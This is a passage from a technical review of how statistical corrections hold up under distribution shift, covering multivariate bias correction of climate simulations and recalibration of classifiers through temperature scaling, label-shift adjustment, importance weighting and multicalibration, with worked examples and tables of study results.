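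The new method reproduced the relations between variables about as well as the established multivariate methods, and plain quantile mapping did only slightly worse than those. Most methods reduced the distance to the observed five-variable distribution by 70 to 90 percent at most grid points. Much of that distance probably came from errors in individual variables, which quantile mapping removes. The multivariate methods helped more with the relations between places. For relative humidity, quantile mapping hardly improved the spatial pattern, while the nested vines and R2D2, which takes the order of ranks from the observations, clearly improved it. But R2D2 distorted the day-to-day persistence of rain.

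### When the bias changes

A correction that matches more features of the past has more ways to be wrong about the future. Van de Velde and colleagues tested this at Uccle, near Brussels, using one regional simulation and observed precipitation, temperature and evaporation. They fitted six correction methods to data from 1970–1989 and evaluated them on 1998–2017. They then ran a river model on both the corrected data and the observed weather, and compared the resulting flows.

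To see whether the bias had changed between the periods, they used the index

R = 2 × |b₂ − b₁| / (|b₂| + |b₁|)

where b₁ and b₂ are the biases in the first and second periods. R is 0 if the bias stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. An R above 1 means that the change exceeds the average size of the bias. Many values passed that mark, especially for heavy rain in winter and summer, winter temperatures and spring evaporation.

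Correction can increase the error even when R is below 1. The bias in the 95th percentile of summer rain fell from 5.09 to 1.89 millimetres, which gives an R of 0.92. Subtracting the old bias would leave an error of −3.2 millimetres, larger in magnitude than the raw simulation's 1.89. A correction that subtracts a constant increases the error whenever the bias shrinks by more than half, and halving the bias gives an R of only 0.67.

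Van de Velde and colleagues scored the river flows by how much the distributions overlap, where 100 percent means they are identical. The table shows the average of their scores over the four seasons.

| Method | Corrects relations between variables | 1970–1989 | 1998–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile delta mapping | no | 91% | 80% |
| Same, with the model's change added to observed data | no | 100% | 79% |
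| R2D2 | yes | 86% | 77% |
| dOTC | yes | 79% | 75% |
| MBCn | yes | 87% | 75% |
| MRQNBC | yes | 80% | 67% |

The second method is guaranteed a perfect score in the fitting years because it returns the observations themselves. All the methods scored worse in the later period, when the two that correct one variable at a time did slightly better than the others. The highest winter river flows, which matter most for floods, were less accurate after correction than before.

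Van de Velde and colleagues found that the errors came mainly from changing biases in rain and evaporation, which carried through every method. The biases in the correlations were mostly small and stable, and adjusting a correlation that is already nearly right can only add noise. Shah and colleagues cite this study as evidence that multivariate methods are affected most when biases change, but Van de Velde and colleagues report that all six methods responded similarly. Their evidence comes from one location and one model, with 20 years of data in each period.

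### Should the past's correlations apply to the future?

A multivariate correction can either keep the correlation between two variables as it was observed in the past or let it change as the model projects. Vrac, Thao and Yiou compared these choices in *Should multivariate bias corrections of climate simulations account for changes of rank*, using the rank correlation between daily temperature and precipitation over Europe. They treated one simulation as the real world, so that its correlations up to 2100 were known, and corrected other simulations towards it.

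With 40 runs of a single climate model, imposing the past correlation gave less biased results until about 2060, and using the projected change in correlation became useful only after that. With 11 runs from different models, imposing the past correlation was better until the end of the century. Leaving the correlation uncorrected was worst. Using the average change over all the runs, which filters out chance fluctuations in individual runs, gave the best results.

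The formula for Meier and colleagues' vine method suggests that the method assumes a fixed dependence between variables. Its first step turns the simulated future days into independent ranks, whatever relation the variables had, and its second step gives them the relation observed in 1980–2009. If the model projects that hot days will become drier relative to other days, that change is lost. Meier and colleagues write that they avoid assuming a fixed dependence because they fit the model's vine to the future period instead of the past, but the second step still imposes the observed relation. The vine method of Funk and colleagues also loses such changes, because its final step restores the projected change in each variable but not in the relations between them.

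### Who benefits from better joint statistics

All the agriculture studies that Shah and colleagues reviewed found a clear benefit from multivariate correction, as did 83 percent of those on snow or on compound events, such as simultaneous heat and drought. Of the studies on general streamflow, only 30 percent found a clear benefit, while 50 percent found a qualified one and 20 percent found little or none.

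The largest crop study in the review, by Galmarini and colleagues, combined 12 wheat models, 8 climate models and 14 correction methods at 21 locations. Errors in simulated yield and growth were systematically lower with the multivariate methods than with those that correct one variable at a time. But in a study of 55 Swedish catchments by Tootoonchi and colleagues, the single-variable methods generally did better across 16 measures of streamflow.

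Shah and colleagues explain the difference by how quickly each system responds. A crop model calculates growth and water stress every day, so an impossible combination of heat, sunlight and rain affects the result at once. A river collects water over days or weeks, so small mismatches between one day's rain and temperature average out. For rivers, total rainfall matters more than its pairing with temperature, and a multivariate method that disturbs the order of wet and dry days can do more harm than good.

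Snow-fed rivers are the exception because snow depends on a temperature threshold. Twenty millimetres of precipitation that falls at −1 °C may stay on the mountain until spring, but at +3 °C it runs off within days. Meyer and colleagues, also in the review, found that MBCn produced more snowfall in Alpine catchments than separate correction did, which changed the season of high water and the projected date when glaciers disappear.

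The 100 percent figure for agriculture rests on few studies, since only six of the 39 list agriculture among their subjects. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that journals may favour positive results. One of the six studies compared two methods and traced the weaker one's problems to an error in a single variable, how often it rained. The comparisons also depend on the errors of the crop or river model. Shah and colleagues point out that a poor correction can give good river flows if its errors happen to cancel those of the river model.

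## Do recalibrated classifiers stay calibrated when the data change?

Corrections to classifiers are easier to test than corrections to climate projections for 2080, which nobody can yet check against the actual weather. Researchers can fit a correction on one set of labelled images, apply it to labelled images of another kind and measure the calibration error.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test of this sort in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on images, text and online advertising data, fitted a temperature on held-out source data, and then tested the classifiers on shifted data. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each to images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared temperature scaling with the uncorrected network and with methods that average many predictions,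 such as ensembles and dropout. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks (ten in this test) trained from different random starting points. Dropout averages repeated runs of a single network with random parts switched off.

Temperature scaling had a low ECE on mildly distorted images, but its ECE rose considerably as the distortion grew. It still did much better than the uncorrected network, though ensembles and dropout tended to do better than both, and ensembles did best under strong distortion. A single network with twice as many filters did not match the ensembles. Most of the ensembles' gain came from the first five networks, although they continued to improve with up to 50. On handwritten digits that had been rotated or moved sideways, every method except the uncorrected network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling. A method that learns a probability distribution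 over the network's weights had the worst accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones.

### Real shifts and a few unrelated images

Findings from synthetic distortions do not always hold for real changes. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks with real shifts and compared ten post-hoc methods. In one task, they trained classifiers to grade breast density on mammograms from one type of scanner and tested them on images from five others. In another, they trained on retinal photographs from the United States and tested on photographs from France and India. Other shifts were between stains on tissue slides and from photographs to sketches and paintings.

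The contents of the calibration set mattered more than the choice of correction method. The methods did best on shifted data when the calibration set included some photographs of textures unrelated to the task, each labeled as equally likely to belong to every class. About one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images worked well for most methods and tasks. With the textures, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based scaling, a method designed for shift that sets a separate temperature for each image, and the differences among all the methods were not statistically significant.

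Adding photographs of textures to the calibration set can improve a classifier's calibration on mammograms from a new scanner, because temperature scaling fits one number for all images and the textures change that number. Suppose a two-class model gives 100 calibration images a confidence of 0.88 and gets 88 right, so it needs no correction. Then add ten textures that it also scores at 0.88, each labeled as half one class and half the other. Each texture counts as half a correct answer, which makes 93 correct out of 110, so the fit lowers the confidence to 0.85. That is 0.03 too low for the original data. On a new scanner, where the model might be right 75 percent of the time at this score, the error falls from 0.13 to 0.10.

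The textures contain no information about the new scanner. They lower the model's confidence everywhere, which helps because classifiers are usually overconfident after a shift. But as in the example, better calibration on the shifted data tended to go with worse calibration on the original data. This happened on five of the eight tasks, and the loss was sometimes substantial for methods that used textures.

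Textures often made ensembles worse on the shifted data, and even more so on the original data. Averaging several models already lowers confidence wherever they disagree, so reducing it further may make it too low.

### The direction of the original error

The networks Guo and colleagues studied in 2017 were overconfident. If a shift makes such a network more overconfident, a temperature fitted on the source data at least moves its confidence in the right direction. Some newer models start out underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their confidence implies. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than one of the older networks (86.2 percent against 81.8 percent) but had a higher ECE (0.094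 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

In a made-up example of what can then go wrong, two models each give a group of images a confidence of 0.88, which corresponds to a gap of 2 between the logits of two classes. On the source data, the first model is underconfident and the second is overconfident. The shift lowers the accuracy of both by 15 percentage points.

| | Underconfident model | Overconfident model |
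|---|---|---|
| Confidence before correction | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy in the source | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Fitted temperature | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Confidence after correction | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy in the target | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Error in the target, uncorrected | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Error in the target, corrected | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The correction raises the first model's confidence just before its accuracy falls, so it nearly doubles the calibration error. It lowers the second model's confidence, which is still too high after the shift but closer to its accuracy. In general, the correction helps if accuracy after the shift is nearer to the corrected confidence than to the original one. For the first model, the halfway point between the two confidences is 0.915, so the correction increases the error if accuracy on these predictions falls below 91.5 percent.

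Hekler and colleagues observed this pattern on 95 distorted versions of ImageNet, made with 19 kinds of distortion at five strengths. As the distortion grew, the calibration error of the uncorrected newer models fell, because distortion raised their confidence relative to their accuracy and so cancelled some of their original underconfidence. Correction removes the underconfidence but leaves the effect of the distortion. Post-hoc correction helped the newer models at the two mildest strengths. At the two strongest, all four methods in the study raised EVA's ECE, and temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 and 0.034.

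The same thing happened with real photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer pictures collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 pictures chosen because an older network misclassified them. Correction improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, and it worsened EVA's even on ImageNet-V2. Two of the three older networks improved on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A, and the third hardly changed. Even so, the corrected newer models had a lower ECE than the corrected older ones under severe shift.

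A user can measure the direction of the error in the source data, but it is harder to know in the target data. Without target labels, any answer depends on an assumption about the kind of shift, as Afrin and Shihab point out in their work on language-model judges.

### When the source has little error to correct

A fitted temperature can also make calibration neither better nor worse. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, classified satellite and aerial images using 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They left the encoders unchanged, trained a small linear classifier on top of each, and fitted a temperature on 400 clear images per dataset. They then added synthetic cloud to the test images.

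On clear images, the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures had an expected calibration error of 0.034. Under the third of five levels of cloud, the average accuracy of all 16 encoders fell from 0.84 to 0.34.

| ECE at the third cloud level | Uncorrected | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Encoders pretrained on general images | 0.241 | 0.251 |

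These models were already close to calibrated on clear images, so the best temperature there was probably close to 1, the value that leaves outputs unchanged. The slight increase under cloud suggests that the fitted temperatures averaged a little below 1, as with the underconfident model above.

The ranking of the images by confidence also broke down, which no single-curve correction can repair. A common safeguard is to send the least confident predictions to a person. Under heavy cloud, setting aside the least confident tenth of predictions barely improved accuracy, because the models were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

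In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) studied a shift in which the images look normal but show new kinds of familiar things, as when a classifier of animal families is shown a species that was not in its training data. In their largest experiment, the classifiers learned 25 broad categories from 383 subtypes and were then tested on 3,872 new subtypes of the same categories. The accuracy of one standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 91.0 to 60.7 percent, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4 to 82.3 percent. Its ECE was 2.5 points on the familiar subtypes and 21.7 on the new ones. Temperature scaling, fitted on the familiar subtypes, narrowed that gap but did not close it.

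To test whether any equal loss of accuracy would have the same effect, Su and colleagues distorted images of the familiar subtypes until the network lost as much accuracy as it had on the new ones. Averaged over four datasets, its confidence fell by 17.3 points on the distorted images and by 9.9 on the new subtypes. Tests that rely on distorted images, including most of those above, can therefore overstate how well calibration holds up when the content of images changes but their quality does not.

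Accuracy fell less when the training data covered the categories densely. With 3,427 species from 25 biological orders in training, it fell by 7 to 13 points on new species of those orders, compared with 29 to 40 points on the other datasets.

### How a shift changes the right temperature

A temperature fitted on source data goes wrong after a shift because the best temperature depends on the data. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives this dependence for a simple graph neural network. Such a network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using information from neighboring nodes.

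The simple version averages the features of a node's neighbours and computes a score t, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. It reports σ(t) as the probability of the first class. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and their scores are bell-shaped with means m and −m and the same standard deviation s. The odds that a node with score t belongs to the first class are then the ratio of the two bell curves at t:

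exp(−(t − m)² / 2s²) / exp(−(t + m)² / 2s²) = exp(2mt / s²)

The true probability is therefore σ(κt), where κ = 2m/s². The model is calibrated if κ is 1, overconfident if κ is below 1 and underconfident if κ is above 1. Dividing the score t by T = 1/κ removes all of the calibration error.

Extra noise in the features increases s and leaves m unchanged, so it can only make the model more overconfident. A change in the links can work in either direction. Let h be the share of links that join two nodes of the same class, with h_s for the source and h_t for the target, and let ρ measure how strong the class signal in the features is relative to the noise. For a model calibrated in the source whose nodes have many neighbours, Bahi obtains

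κ = [(2h_t − 1) × (1 + 4h_s(1 − h_s)ρ)] / [(2h_s − 1) × (1 + 4h_t(1 − h_t)ρ)]

In an example with ρ = 1, 80 percent of links in the source join nodes of the same class. If the share falls to 65 percent in the target, neighbours are less informative about a node's class and κ is 0.43. Predictions with a confidence of 0.88 are then right 70 percent of the time. If the share rises to 90 percent, κ is 1.61 and predictions with that confidence are right 96 percent of the time.

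Bahi also added noise to the features of five real graphs and compared a temperature fitted on the source with one fitted on the target's labels.

| Graph | Uncorrected ECE | Source temperature | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
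| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The source temperature improved calibration on four graphs and worsened it on roman-empire. There, the model was underconfident by 0.07 before the noise and overconfident by as much as 0.57 under the strongest noise, the same reversal as in the example of the two models. The last column shows that a single temperature was enough on every graph if the target's labels were known. Bahi tried to find that temperature without labels by estimating the model's accuracy on the target from its unlabelled outputs. On amazon-ratings the estimate was 0.81 when the true accuracy was 0.38, and the resulting temperature raised the ECE to 0.432.

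### A separate temperature for each case

Several methods replace the single temperature with one that varies from case to case. Bahi's analysis implies that this doesn't help if the shift changes κ equally for every node, because the best temperature is then the same for all of them. Varying the temperature can help only if the shift affects some cases more than others, and the method then needs a signal that identifies those cases.

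One possible signal is how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method that uses this distance to adjust the temperature. It helped substantially on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides and had little effect on many of the other tasks.

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets the temperature by the rank of a prediction's confidence instead of its size. The reasoning is similar to that for quantile delta mapping, which ties a climate model's bias to a rank. If a shift stretches or shrinks all the logits but roughly keeps the order of the confidences, the ranks and temperatures stay roughly the same. The paper reports that the method has lower calibration error than the methods it is compared with as the shift becomes more severe. But ranks contain no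 information about accuracy, so if the model becomes much less accurate while the order of its confidences stays the same, the method assigns the same temperatures as before.

### When people disagree about the label

The standard of correctness can also change while the inputs stay the same. Most calibration sets give each case one label, usually the majority's choice. If 60 of 100 people say that one sentence follows from another, the majority label gives that answer a probability of 1. A model that always picks the majority's answer on such pairs is counted as correct every time, so fitting a temperature to majority labels pushes its confidence towards 1. A model meant to reflect how people answer should give that answer a probability of 0.6.

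Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to the full distribution of people's answers. The data were photographs with about 51 human labels each and sentence pairs with 100 judgements each. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the temperature fitted to majority labels gave a worse Brier score against people's answers than the temperature fitted to those answers. The difference averaged 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentence pairs, and isotonic regression gave similar results. The temperatures fitted to people's answers were 1.26 to 3.48 times higher.

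Only the results for photographs isolate the effect of the labels, because they come from the ordinary test set of the collection on which the models were trained. That effect is small. The sentence pairs were selected for being ambiguous, so they were probably harder than the data used to fit the majority-label temperature. On one of the two sets of pairs, the models were right only 50 to 53 percent of the time, and the temperature fitted to people's answers also gave the lower ECE, 0.04 to 0.05 against 0.15 to 0.24. If only the labels had changed, the majority-label temperature should have done better on majority labels. Much of the large gap for language therefore looks like ordinary shift in the inputs.

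### What holds up better, and at what cost

Ensembles have the most consistent record. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models on both original and shifted data, whichever correction they used. Correcting each model before averaging worked better on the shifted data, while correcting the average usually worked better on the original data. An ensemble of three takes three times as much computation to train and run as a single model.

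Ensembles that save compute by sharing one encoder may give less protection. Lehmann and colleagues trained five linear classifiers on top of the same encoder. For one encoder, Prithvi, this lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third cloud level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. All five classifiers received the same encoder outputs, so when cloud distorted those outputs, their predictions would tend to differ less than those of separately trained networks.

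Pretraining on a large collection of images also helps. In tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, whichever correction was used. The same architecture did worse when trained from scratch, so model size does not explain the difference. Ensembles of fine-tuned models were the best calibrated overall.

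The benefit depends on the pretraining data and method. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned their models to recognise skin lesions, the newer networks lost their unusual robustness, and their calibration error rose with their classification error as image quality fell. Among the satellite encoders, those pretrained on satellite and aerial images had a higher average ECE than the general ones at all five strengths of all three kinds of distortion. The two groups also differ in architecture and training recipe, so the pretraining data may not be the cause.

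Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty about its own fit. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The Gaussian process also took more tuning and computation to train. Like the textures, it improves calibration on the target data but worsens it on the source data, so whether it is worth using depends on how often the sky is cloudy.

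Other methods change how the model is trained. Label smoothing gives the true class a target slightly below 1, and entropy regularisation penalises very confident predictions. When Roschewitz and colleagues used both, their uncorrected models had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of those the ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. The combination often worsened calibration on the original data. Once a post-hoc correction was added, no training method was consistently better than another.

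Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, try to avoid that price. They start from the idea that shifts mostly alter fine detail, such as noise and texture, and that networks become overconfident by relying on it. In each round of training they blur away the fine detail in a random share of the images. Blurring alone leaves the model underconfident on ordinary images, so they add a safeguard. At each step they compute two gradients, which give the directions for reducing the classification loss and the calibration error on unblurred images. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the first:

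g = g_main − (g_main · g_cal / |g_cal|²) × g_cal

With g_main = (2, −1) and g_cal = (0, 1), the result is (2, 0), so the step still improves classification and no longer works against calibration. The guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps and for the calibration error on training images. On tissue slides from hospitals not in the training data, the method cut a variant of the ECE by 40 percent. It also works with post-hoc correction, but requires retraining the network on its original images, which users of post-hoc correction often cannot do.

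## What can be corrected without labels from the new setting?

On Bahi's graphs, a single temperature was enough when fitted to the target's labels, but fitting it to unlabelled outputs made calibration much worse on one graph. Labels are usually scarce. A hospital that installs a classifier soon has thousands of new X-rays but may wait months for the diagnoses that show which predictions were right.

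### Two targets that look the same

Unlabelled data are not enough without further assumptions, as a short proof by Afrin and Shihab shows. In their example, every target case has the same input and therefore the same score. The event happens in a quarter of the cases in one possible world and in three quarters in another. The source data and the unlabelled target data are identical in both worlds, so any correction procedure must return the same probability q in both. Its error is |q − 1/4| in one world and |q − 3/4| in the other. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. The smallest possible worst-case error is therefore 1/4, at q = 1/2. More unlabelled cases would not help, because they would also be identical in both worlds.

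Unlabelled data from the target setting may fit both a world where an event happens in a quarter of cases with a given input and one where it happens in three quarters. An assumption about the shift can rule one out. Covariate shift assumes that the outcome depends on the input in the same way in the source and the target, so if the event happens in a quarter of the source cases with that input, it can't happen in three quarters of those in the target. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for accuracy. Source data, unlabelled target data and an assumption about the shift together determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target only if they also determine how the outcome depends on the input there.

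The data do not show which assumption is right. In the specialist clinic from the first section, half the patients are sick. Suppose the telltale pattern appears on 90 percent of the sick patients' X-rays and 10 percent of the healthy patients'. At a new hospital, it appears on 18 percent of all X-rays. Covariate shift and label shift both explain this, but they imply different things about the patients:

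| At the new hospital | Under covariate shift | Under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are sick | 24.4% | 10% |
| Chance of disease with the pattern | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of disease without it | 10% | 1.2% |

Garg and colleagues make this argument with two overlapping bell curves and conclude that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under both kinds of shift.

"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" proposes a method that often gives good estimates of a classifier's accuracy on target data without target labels. The method finds the confidence threshold at which the share of source cases above it equals the source accuracy. If the classifier is right 80 percent of the time and 80 percent of source cases have a confidence above 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If only 65 percent of target cases exceed 0.6, the estimated target accuracy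 is 65 percent. On shifts that included distorted photographs, newly collected test sets and new subtypes of familiar classes, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The paper also proves that the method must fail on some other shifts.

### Weighting the source data

Under covariate shift, the chance p(y|x) of each outcome y given the input x does not change, so one can calculate how well a correction would do in the target without any labels from there. Let p_s(x) and p_t(x) be the frequencies of the input in the source and the target. The average loss in the target, such as the Brier score, is

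E_t[loss] = Σ p_t(x) × p(y|x) × loss = Σ p_s(x) × p(y|x) × w(x) × loss = E_s[w(x) × loss]

where w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x) and the sums run over all inputs and outcomes. One therefore fits the temperature or the Platt curve to the labelled source cases, but counts each case w(x) times. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

When the two groups that share a score of 0.7 shift from equal shares to 20 and 80 percent, their weights are 0.4 and 1.6. The weighted event rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.58, the same as after refitting with target labels.

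In practice nobody knows the two frequencies, so one trains a second classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If a share ρ of its training examples comes from the target, and it gives an input the probability c(x) of being a target case, the weight is

w(x) = ((1 − ρ) / ρ) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

With equal numbers of inputs from the old and new settings, an input with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses such weights for Platt scaling and temperature scaling.

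Weighting requires overlap. If an input occurs in the target but never in the source, the weight divides by zero, and no source label shows how often the event happens there. Thin overlap is also a problem, because a few cases then carry most of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

Suppose 100 labelled source cases include 90 from group A and 10 from group B, and the target has the reverse mix. The weights are 0.11 for group A and 9 for group B. The effective sample size is 12, so the correction is about as unreliable as one based on 12 labelled target cases.

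*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that its weights may be unbounded and tries to create overlap. It learns a new description of the inputs in which source and target cases look alike, and computes the weights on that description. The outcome must then depend on the new description in the same way in both settings, which is different from assuming this of the original inputs. If the description leaves out details that affect the outcome, its relation to the outcome can change with the mix of inputs.

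Someone who cannot correct for a shift may still be able to bound its effect. *C-GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training language models, chooses a threshold so that about 88 percent of new cases from the source score at or below it. In the target, that share can fall by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. With a distance of 0.1, the share is at least about 78 percent. *C-GRPO* sets the threshold on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and reports that the share stayed well above the theoretical minimum even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Staying above the minimum is weak evidence of transfer, because the minimum falls towards zero as the two distributions overlap less.

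### Correcting for new class frequencies

Label shift has an exact remedy, provided that the classifier is calibrated in the source. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, consider a medical study that deliberately recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A classifier trained on these people overestimates the risk in the general population. Let π_i be the share of class i in the source, π′_i its share in the target and p_i the classifier's probability for class i. Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability:

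p′_i = (π′_i / π_i) × p_i / Σ_j (π′_j / π_j) × p_j

For the patient with the pattern, p is 0.9 for sick and 0.1 for healthy. If the share of sick people falls from 50 to 10 percent, the ratios are 0.2 and 1.8:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 1.8 × 0.1) = 0.5

The same formula turns 0.1 into 0.012. With two classes, it adds the same constant to every logit, which is Platt scaling with a slope of 1. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it always leaves 0.5 unchanged and moves 0.9 and 0.1 by equal amounts in opposite directions.

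The new frequencies are often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate them from the unlabelled outputs with an EM algorithm, an iterative way to find the parameters that make the data most likely. It starts with the source frequencies, corrects every new case with the formula, takes the average corrected probability of each class as the next estimate of its frequency, and repeats. At the new hospital, 18 percent of patients score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, so the first estimate is that 24.4 percent of patients are sick. The next estimates are 16.2, 13.2, 11.7 and 11.0 percent, and they converge to 10 percent. Under covariate shift, the first estimate would already be correct, and each further iteration would make it worse.

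An older method estimates the new class shares from the confusion matrix, which records, for each true class, how often the classifier predicts each class. Suppose the classifier flags 90 percent of sick patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, and it flags 18 percent of the new patients. The share q of new patients who are sick then satisfies 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.18, so q is again 10 percent.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical datasets. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases of each class and built test sets in which the rarer class made up 20 percent. The table gives the share of correct classifications, averaged over 100 networks per dataset.

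| Data | EM estimate of the 20% class | Uncorrected | After EM | With the true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

These test sets satisfy the assumption because the researchers changed the mix by leaving out cases from one class. They did not check whether the assumption holds between two real hospitals. On an artificial dataset where the frequencies had not changed, the correction reduced accuracy from 87.0 to 86.9 percent. The researchers therefore recommend first testing whether a change in frequencies would make the new data significantly more likely. On the artificial data, this test detected every real change and raised no false alarms. But the test assumes label shift, so it would also come out positive at the new hospital if the true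 cause were covariate shift.

Later work has mostly examined the requirement for calibration. If a classifier gives a class an average probability of 55 percent when its true share is 50 percent, the EM algorithm finds a shift where there is none. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows that temperature scaling leaves this kind of error. Its remedy is to add correction terms for individual classes before running EM. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), this outperformed two methods that retrain the classifier with new weights. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that EM is guaranteed to find the true class frequencies only if the full set of class probabilities is calibrated. Calibrating only the confidence in the top class, as most recalibration does, is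 not enough.

Every class in the target must also occur in the source, as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) states. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adapts the estimate of class frequencies to data that arrive one case at a time, and *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates the calibration error. When label shift holds, recalibrating with estimated class frequencies can work almost as well as using the true ones. It did so in a simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), where one class grew from 50 to 80 percent.

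### Preparing for many targets at once

Importance weighting needs a sample of inputs from each new target. Multicalibration tries to make a model safe for many targets before anyone has seen them. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, choose a collection of functions c of the input and require that, for every one of them,

|E_s[c(X) × (Y − p(X))]| ≤ α

where p(X) is the prediction and α a small tolerance. If c is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, this means that the predictions are right on average for smokers.

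The protection follows from importance weighting. Under covariate shift, the average error in the target is

E_t[Y − p(X)] = E_s[w(X) × (Y − p(X))]

If the weight function w belongs to the collection, the right-hand side is at most α in absolute value. Otherwise it can exceed α, as it does for the two groups with a score of 0.7. With c = 1 for everyone, their errors of 0.2 and −0.2 cancel. With the weights 0.4 and 1.6, the sum is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 = −0.12, the error that appeared when the mix changed. A check against these weights would have found this error in the source data.

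To meet the condition, one searches labelled source data for a function c that correlates with the remaining errors, adjusts the predictions along c, and repeats until no such function remains. This is still a post-hoc correction, but it uses each case's features as well as its score.

The condition above is a weak form of multicalibration, also called multiaccuracy. It protects only the average prediction over the whole target, such as the expected number of deaths. Calibration requires the condition to hold among cases with similar predictions as well. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove that this stronger property carries over to the target with an additional error proportional to the distance between the true weight function and the nearest one in the collection. If the collection contains no function close to the true one, the bound is too loose to help.

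Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American health surveys. They predicted death within 15 years for 20,050 adults in one survey and applied the predictions to 19,738 people in another, which had a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. The death rate was 27.7 percent in the first survey and 17.6 percent in the second.

| Method | Error in the estimated death rate, in percentage points |
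|---|---|
| Use the first survey's death rate | 10.1 |
| Importance weighting | 2.4 |
| Random forest (a model made of many decision trees) | 1.1 |
| Random forest after multicalibration | 0.5 |

The correction did not always help smaller groups as much. Among people aged 18 to 24, 2.2 percent died. The random forest overestimated this rate by 6.0 percentage points and the corrected forest by 1.8, while importance weighting was almost exact.

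In another experiment, they estimated how many Americans had voted in 2014 from 31,319 online interviews, under artificial shifts of increasing strength. When the shift followed a logistic formula, correcting errors found with ridge regression, a linear method, worked well. Using decision trees to find the errors left a considerable error under that shift, but worked well when the shift itself followed a tree. Ye and Li found in simulations that trees worked better with curved, irregular subgroups, and that no method helped much when the variables defining the groups were missing from the data. They also found that correcting for many small groups could slightly increase the overall error.

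*HappyMap* (2023) uses the same approach to extend the guarantee from averages to individual predictions and measures of uncertainty. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and Liu, 2024) lets the functions depend on the outcome as well as the input, which can also cover some changes in the relation between them. This method assumes that some other relation stays the same, instead of assuming covariate shift.

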